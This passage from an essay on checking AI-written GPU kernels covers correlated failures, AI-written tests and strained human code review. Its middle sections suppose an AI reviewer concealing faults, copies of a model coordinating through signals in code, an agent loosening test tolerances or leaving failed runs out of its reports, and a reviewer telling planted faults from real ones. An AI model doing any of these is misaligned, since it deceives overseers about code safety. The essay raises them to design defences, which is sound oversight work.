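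*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which applies its method to 12 models and 224 problems, attributes the students' shared failures partly to ambiguous specifications. But Knight and Leveson had corrected the specification after an earlier experiment, and in their opinion none of the shared faults came from a defect in it.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The original paper claimed only that, for this one problem, the versions didn't fail independently, so several versions together might be less reliable than the theory predicts. Knight and Leveson didn't say that voting was useless.

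Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs from the original specification, 23 in each of three programming languages. Of these, 21 failed the acceptance test, and the agents got no chance to repair them. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, compares the number of inputs on which two or more programs failed with the number expected if programs failed independently.

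| Programmers and language | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

For Pascal, the actual number of joint failures is ten times the prediction for the students and 71 times the prediction for the agents. The agents' programs failed less often, and the prediction shrinks quickly as programs improve, so the larger ratio doesn't mean that the agents' mistakes are seven times as correlated. The agents had only about a third as many joint failures as the students, but someone who relied on the prediction would have been far too confident in the agents' programs. The totals in the three languages were nearly equal, which suggests that the shared mistakes come from the agents or the problem and that switching languages wouldn't help much.

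Even so, Ron and colleagues found that voting among a group of agent-written versions was more reliable on average than using a single version, although correlation reduced the benefit.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, the rate was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

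These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they aren't the correlation in the formula for missed faults. The comparison with chance also treats all wrong answers as equally tempting, which is rarely true. But auditors still have reason to worry, because some mistakes in code are also more tempting than others. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

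Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure builds on an earlier one,

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of the faults independently, they will both catch 81 percent and both miss 1 percent, so their expected agreement is 82 percent. If they agree on 91 percent, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Across 130 models, the scores rose with accuracy, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers.

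The same team had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was more accurate, answering 51 percent of the multiple-choice version correctly, compared with 41 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Across all nine judges, the correlation between the score a judge gave a model and the model's similarity to that judge averaged 0.84. After allowing for accuracy, it was between 0.35 and 0.65, so the judges seemed to favor models that make the same mistakes as they do.

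Both studies used models that are now old, and both measured similarity mainly through multiple-choice answers. A model reviewing a kernel can run it and correct its first impression, so its mistakes may be less similar to other models' mistakes than these studies found. The experiment with coding agents is closer to the auditor's problem, and it also found shared failures.

### Tests that copy the code's mistakes

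A model that tests its own code may repeat its mistakes in the tests. Suppose it writes GELU without the factor of 0.5. For an input of 1, the kernel returns about 1.683 instead of 0.841. If the model derives the expected value from that code, the test will require 1.683 and the faulty kernel will pass.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that when models wrote tests after writing faulty code, the tests detected only 14 percent of the faults, significantly fewer than tests the models wrote independently of the code.

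AI-written tests can miss most hard-to-detect faults even when the models get detailed instructions. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) studied such faults in code from five models. Even when the models writing the tests had inputs known to trigger the faults and an explicit description of the intended behavior, their tests caught at most about 30 percent of them. A test can use an input that triggers a fault and still miss the fault if it expects the wrong output. The paper concludes that people still have to check the oracle, the part of a test that decides which output is right.

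*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports much better results for the models. Their tests caught 69 percent of 29 real bugs in Python software, whereas the existing human-written tests caught 17.2 percent. The comparison is uneven because the models had relevant context from each project and the study looked at tests for use when someone fixes a bug, while the human tests were general-purpose. The result does suggest that a model can write a good test once it is directed to the right part of the code.

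Kernel testing avoids part of this problem, since the PyTorch reference supplies the expected output and the model only has to choose the inputs and tolerances. The model can still make the same mistake when writing the kernel and when testing it. For example, a model that wrote a softmax kernel without considering a row of three numbers may not test one either.

### Misreadings, blind spots and concealment

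A writer and a reviewer can let the same fault through for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

The model that writes a kernel and the model that reviews it may both misread the specification. For example, a task might ask for a row of numbers divided by its standard deviation. One common formula for the standard deviation divides by the number of values, N, and another divides by N − 1. If the task intends one and both models assume the other, the reviewer will approve the wrong kernel and may write tests that the wrong kernel passes. The two results differ by about 15 percent for a row of four numbers but by only 0.012 percent for a row of 4,096, so a numerical test with an ordinary tolerance wouldn't reveal the mistake on the longer row.

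They may also interpret the task correctly but overlook the same problem. The students who compared cosines knew they had to compare angles but didn't consider the limits of floating-point arithmetic. Two models might both wrongly treat a barrier as unnecessary. Rewriting the specification won't correct that mistake, but a test that delays some of the threads might expose the fault.

A reviewer conceals a fault when it recognizes the fault but deliberately leaves it out of its report. Two copies of one model might do this without communicating, because both could respond the same way to the same pattern in the code. Goel and colleagues mention scheming between similar models as a possibility but don't test it. Their similarity scores couldn't distinguish a concealed fault from a missed one, because the reviewer gives the same answer in both cases.

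An auditor can make coordination harder by removing comments and renaming variables before the review, since comments and variable names could carry a signal from the writer to the reviewer. This won't help if the signal is in the structure of the code. It also removes information that an honest reviewer could use.

### Different models and human references

The simplest remedy for a shared blind spot is to have a model from another company review the code, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest the benefit may be limited. In their larger set, after allowing for other factors, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. Sharing a basic design added about 8 points. Both effects are small compared with the overall rate of agreement on wrong answers, which was 42 percent.

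Models from different companies don't reliably make different mistakes either. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer in 99.87 percent of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Diverse double-compiling can use a compiler from before language models existed, but a company looking for an AI reviewer has no equally independent option.

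A second review can still find more bugs. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares reviewers that continue the same conversation, start afresh or use a different model. In reviews by the same model, 52.2 percent of the findings made by either review were made by both. If each review reported ten faults, about seven would be the same, and the second review would add about three. A company can use those three without assuming that the reviews are independent. It needs that assumption only if it treats two clean reports as proof that the code is safe.

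A human-written reference is a better defense against a shared misreading, especially if the person writes it before seeing the kernel. The reference can be wrong too, and several people may make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

Konstantinou's results also suggest that the model writing the tests shouldn't see the kernel. But a model that sees the code can aim tests at its weak points, such as the spare slots in the softmax kernel. A company could ask for tests written with and without access to the code, and take the expected outputs for both from the human-written reference.

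### Planting faults to measure a reviewer

An engineer can estimate how often a reviewer misses faults by planting some in correct kernels, for example by deleting a barrier in one and changing an array index in another. The engineer then mixes these with unchanged kernels and gives them all to the reviewer without labels. The share of planted faults it misses estimates its miss rate, and the share of unchanged kernels it flags estimates its false alarm rate.

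The same test can measure how correlated the models' misses are. Suppose two models review 200 planted faults and each misses 20. If their misses are independent, they should miss about two of the same faults. If they miss 11 of the same faults, or 5.5 percent of the total, the correlation is 0.5. This measure is more useful than a similarity score from exam questions because it concerns the faults the company wants to catch.

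It takes many planted faults to show that a reviewer's miss rate is low. A reviewer that catches all 60 planted faults could still miss almost 5 percent of such faults. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, it would have to catch about 300 in a row. The result also applies only to faults like those planted. Engineers can easily delete a barrier, but few would think of planting the biased rounding that ruined GPT-2's training. A reviewer that could tell planted faults from real ones could also conceal the real ones by reporting only the planted ones.

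Li and colleagues tested KernelAudit with constructed examples of this kind. It caught 10 of 12 kernels with planted output faults and cleared all four correct ones. In another set, it rejected 56 of 60 kernels that called NVIDIA's libraries instead of doing the work themselves, as the task required. It caught both kernels that tampered with the timer but missed the one that hid work on another stream. The researchers warn that these results don't show how much the audit would catch in general. They also couldn't verify that they hadn't used the examples to set its thresholds.

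### Checks without a model

KernelAudit uses no language model to reach a verdict, and anyone with the code and a suitable GPU can repeat its experiments. Anyone can also recheck a Lean proof, even if a model wrote it.

Mechanical checks also miss some cases. Li and colleagues compared KernelAudit's search for library use with a simpler rule, which flags a kernel if its own code accounts for at most half of the running time. Human reviewers had found undeclared library use in 34 kernels. KernelAudit flagged 29 of these and the simpler rule flagged 33. But the simpler rule also flagged 48 of the 80 kernels that the reviewers had cleared, compared with 14 for KernelAudit.

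Li and colleagues disclose that AI coding assistants helped build their tools, so AI was still involved in the process even though it doesn't give the verdict. This is less worrying than using a model as the judge, because the finished program applies fixed rules. Engineers can read it and test it on planted faults once, and that work remains useful for every later kernel. A model that judges each kernel afresh may give a different verdict when the prompt is reworded or the check is run again.

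It also matters who runs the program. An agent that can edit the test harness could loosen a tolerance, and one that reports its own results could leave out a failed run. An agent could do either without bad intent, since it may treat a failing test as an obstacle to finishing its task. KernelAudit fixes its thresholds in advance and detects any change to them. It starts a fresh process for each kernel and, like NVIDIA's harness, checks whether the kernel has replaced the timing functions. A company could also run the harness on a machine where the agent can't change files, and take the results directly from the harness instead of from the agent's summary.

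An engineer can leave a bug-hunting program unread, as Lebar did, because a mistake in it causes either a false alarm, which someone can check, or a missed bug, which would have gone unnoticed without the program. But if passing a program's tests is enough to release a kernel, a mistake in that program can send faulty code into production. Someone should read such a program and confirm that it rejects kernels with known faults.

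## How much expert review is needed, and how much there is

Even with better tests and proofs, people still have to read the specifications, the programs that decide which kernels a company releases, and the kernels that no tool can verify. Whether they can keep up depends on how many faults a careful reader finds and how many hours qualified readers have.

### How many faults a reader finds

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, mostly software engineers, to review a 160-line change to a Java program. The change let new users register on a website and contained two security flaws. It protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. It also wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file if the database reported an error.

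Of the 33 people given no special instructions, seven noticed MD5 (21 percent) and one noticed the log (3 percent). In a group of 41 told to look for security problems, 25 noticed MD5 (61 percent) and 19 noticed the log (46 percent). Adding a checklist made no significant difference, even when it had only seven questions, all relevant to the code.

Knowledge mattered as well as attention. People who missed MD5 most often blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. The one person who found the log without being told to look for security problems worked at a bank that warns its staff about such logs. Two security engineers who tried the task in advance found both flaws. The 150 participants were volunteers whose only reward was a $5 donation to charity, so they may have read less carefully than they would at work.

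Paying reviewers doesn't guarantee a thorough review either. When researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known flaws, none of them found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily better reviewers. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

No published experiment seems to measure how many faults experts find in AI-written kernels, and the figures for web security are a poor substitute. GPU experts might do better, since they know where kernels usually go wrong. They might also do worse, because a missing barrier is harder to notice than MD5, which appears by name in the code. The effect of the instructions seems more likely to apply to kernels. A company could ask one reader to look only for races and another only for numerical faults, instead of asking both whether the kernel looks all right.

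### A company that doubled its output

A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues can review before it is merged. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

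The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

Combined with the growth in volume, these shares show roughly what happened for every 1,000 pull requests the company used to handle.

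| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 390 | 650 |
| A person approved without comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| No person reviewed | 110 | 990 |

After the mandate, people commented on more pull requests, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, and most of the extra review work was approving pull requests without comment.

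The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues consider essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because engineers would have reverted more changes if the new code had often broken the product.

The merge rate and the falling share of reverts are weak evidence that the code was as good as before. The merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are, and the company had made review more automatic and, late in the period, began approving some changes without a person. Reverts count only the faults that somebody noticed and traced to a particular change. Their share also fell partly because the number of pull requests grew so fast. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated 40 percent, while pull requests per developer rose by 80 percent.

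Kernel faults could go unrecorded in such statistics for a long time, as BLOOM's drifting copies and the FlashAttention failure suggest. The company in the study sells business software, where faults are more likely to lead to complaints.

Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Of these, 47 percent said that since AI-assisted coding began, they more often review code less thoroughly than they want to, while 19 percent said they do so less often. Forty percent said subtly incorrect code had become more common, and 26 percent said it had become less common. Developers who used AI to review code had no less trouble keeping up. Only about 9 percent of those invited took part, so people with strong opinions may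 be overrepresented.

In the same survey, 71 percent of respondents said their reviews had shifted toward higher-level matters such as design and intent. That shift may suit ordinary software, but many of the worst kernel faults are low-level, such as a missing barrier or a running total kept in the wrong number format.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied open-source projects from AI developers. By June 2026, the number of human review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of its early-2024 level for pull requests with detectable AI use, and to 46 percent for the rest. The increase in code may explain the decline, without reviewers having become careless. The typical regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code, and spreading the same number of comments over that many more lines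 would reduce the rate to about 35 percent of its earlier level.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review.

### How PyTorch rations attention

PyTorch's developers have to make these decisions for kernels and compilers. AI now writes many of the changes proposed to PyTorch, and in May 2026 its compiler team discussed how to handle them. In the playbook it published afterward, PyTorch (2026) describes what some team members already do and asks the others to do the same.

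When AI writes code that a person would otherwise have written, a person must read every line, and whoever submits the code is responsible for all of it. Submitters also have to make review easier. They should explain what the reviewer is unlikely to know, suggest an order for reading a large change, and separate cosmetic edits from those that change what the code does. Reviewers should ask an AI their questions first and take only the unresolved ones to the submitter, who is expected to answer in person.

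Agents can also produce dozens of small bug fixes at once, so the team should agree that the fixes are worth the reviewers' time before anyone starts generating them.

PyTorch doesn't accept unreviewed AI code into its main repository. Several experiments with such code are in separate repositories, and each still has a person who is responsible for it and reviews its overall design. The code has to sit behind an interface that a person designed, so that the team could discard and rewrite all of it. PyTorch will consider unreviewed code for the main repository if it comes with a verifier that people have reviewed, but there is no precedent for this yet.

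The team plans to approve low-risk changes automatically so that reviewers can concentrate on difficult ones. Only maintainers who could already approve changes to the affected files would qualify. An AI tool would check each change against a fixed list of questions, such as whether it makes the main processor wait for the GPU. The person who knows an area best would have until a deadline to comment on a change there, after which ordinary review would be enough for it to go in.

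These rules put human attention where it is most useful, but automatic approval relies on trusting the submitter, and the xz attacker spent more than a year earning that kind of trust. The playbook also includes no data on how many faults its reviewers catch, so a team that adopted it would still need to measure that.

Expert reviewers may also be hard to find. In *AI Coding*, the PyTorch developer Edward Yang (ezyang) says there was always a shortage of code reviewers, even before language models. He quotes a question about tlparse, a tool that reads PyTorch's compiler logs, from someone who struggled to find people able to review AI-written changes in Rust and JavaScript. Reviewers for GPU kernels are probably scarcer still, because far more people know JavaScript than know a GPU's memory model.

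### Reading 2,638 kernels

An expert would need 5,276 hours, or about three years of full-time work, to read all 2,638 kernels that Shah and Shrestha tested if each took two hours. Two hours is enough to read about 120 lines at one minute a line.

Few engineers could review full time. The median developer in Newman and colleagues' survey reviews code for six to ten hours a week. An expert who reviews for eight hours a week, 44 weeks a year, does 352 hours of review, so the job would take 15 experts a year. The AMD kernel competitions received more than twice that many submissions in an average day.

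The obvious alternative is to read a random sample. If a share *f* of the kernels is faulty and a reader catches a share *d* of the faults, the chance of finding at least one fault in *n* kernels is

1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

If 1 percent of kernels are faulty and a reader catches half the faults, reviewing a sample of 100 has a 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent, chance of finding at least one fault. The review would take 200 hours, and the company would most likely find nothing. Even a reader who caught every fault would have only a 63 percent chance of finding one. For a 95 percent chance, the reader who catches half would need to review about 600 kernels, which takes 1,200 hours.

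The assumption that a reader catches half the faults is a guess. At the detection rates for MD5, the chance of finding a fault in 100 kernels would be 19 percent for readers without instructions and 46 percent for readers with them.

If the reader finds no faults in 100 kernels, the company can say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 6 percent of the collection is faulty. Most of the faulty kernels would also go unread, since the whole collection would contain about 26 and the sample would include about one of them.

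Random samples are better at catching common problems than rare ones. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research have to explain it to an outside expert without AI help. If 10 percent of projects would fail, 22 random audits have a 90 percent chance of catching at least one. If only 1 percent would fail, the same chance requires 230 audits. The proposal still needs a trial at a company.

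### Getting more from the same hours

A company can improve these odds without hiring anyone by reviewing the kernels most likely to be faulty. Suppose a fifth of the kernels contain four-fifths of the faults, perhaps because they use atomic operations or run on a new chip, and 4 percent of the kernels in that group are faulty. A reviewer who has a 50 percent chance of catching each fault and reads 100 kernels from the group has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one fault, compared with 39 percent for 100 kernels chosen at random from the whole collection.

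However, somebody planting a flaw would choose a kernel that looks low-risk. The company could therefore read 80 kernels from the risky group and pick the other 20 at random from the rest. Reading the 80 alone still gives an 80 percent chance of finding a fault. The calculation depends on knowing which kernels are risky, and a company can learn this only by recording where past faults turned up.

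Short specifications save more time when many kernels do the same job. If the 2,638 kernels perform 100 different operations, an expert who spends four hours specifying each operation could finish in 400 hours. A proof tool or a strong set of tests would then have to check every kernel against its specification. Experts can reuse tests in the same way. A contract for softmax could list the awkward widths, the treatment of NaN and the allowed rounding error, and apply to every softmax kernel. If the contract takes ten hours to write and saves two hours of reading per kernel, it recovers that time after five kernels.

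Writing a rule down also lets less specialized reviewers apply it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments in which an AI reviewer caught all the textbook bugs, but detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent for bugs that broke an unstated convention, such as how insurers calculate a premium for part of a year. Kernels have unstated conventions too, such as which number format a running total should use.

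Simpler code takes less time to read. Suppose a 3,000-line kernel takes 10 percent less time to run than a 300-line version. At one minute a line, the longer one takes 45 more hours to read. If the kernel accounts for 1 percent of a model's running time, the longer version saves only 0.1 percent overall. On a training run that costs $100 million, that is $100,000, which probably exceeds the cost of the expert's time. But a company short of experts can't quickly hire more, and the same person could read nine 300-line kernels in those 45 hours.

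A second, independent team is useful for the few kernels where a fault would do the most harm. If each team catches half the faults, the two together catch three-quarters, or fewer if they tend to miss the same ones. Reading each kernel twice is a poor way to search a large collection. With 200 hours, reading 100 kernels once gives a 39 percent chance of finding a fault, while reading 50 kernels twice gives at most a 31 percent chance.

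### Whether reviewers keep their skill

All of this assumes that experts remain good at reading code they no longer write. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomized experiments in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote their finding that AI use impaired "conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities" and didn't save significant time on average. *Agents That Teach* (2026) reports that the developers with AI scored 17 percent lower on a later comprehension test, and that those who delegated all the coding did worst.

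Scores depended on how people used AI. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), learners who asked AI about concepts scored above 65 percent. A trainee who asks why a kernel needs a barrier may therefore learn more than one who asks only for a working kernel.

These experiments tested people learning something new, so they don't show that experienced engineers forget how to find a race condition. The evidence on experienced developers is mostly self-reported. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2 percent of the practitioners surveyed named skill degradation as a problem, though the paper notes that this doesn't establish a measurable change in ability. Such surveys could also understate the problem. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites a 2024 finding by Joyner and colleagues that people may not notice their own skills declining.

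Developers may be getting less practice. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reports that engineers who work with AI learn fewer programming languages or learn them more superficially, and suggests that reading code is becoming less relevant. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, whom Bodkin and colleagues also quote, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Using AI doesn't have to weaken skill. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) studied competitive programmers whose practice records suggested they were using AI, for example by solving more problems on the first try. Among newcomers who reached the ICPC, a major programming contest, those whose records shifted further in this direction tended to do better without AI. This may be partly because the qualifying rounds had already removed people who let AI replace practice. Yao argues that two programmers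 can produce the same work with AI but differ greatly in skill, and that a test without AI can help tell them apart.

The next generation of reviewers may be a bigger problem than the current one. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites payroll data through September 2025 in which employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was about 20 percent below its late-2022 peak. AI may not account for the whole decline. The same review reports Anthropic's concern that junior engineers who rely on AI may never learn to check its code. Young developers who do get jobs may also learn less from their colleagues. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62 percent said reviewing felt less like mentoring than it used to, and 19 percent disagreed.

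A company could track how well its reviewers find faults by having them review kernels with planted faults, without AI help. Five kernels per person each quarter would take ten hours, about a tenth of the review time of someone who reviews eight hours a week. Five results are too few to judge one person, but 15 reviewers would produce 75, enough to notice a fall in the team's detection rate from 50 to 30 percent before a real fault revealed it.
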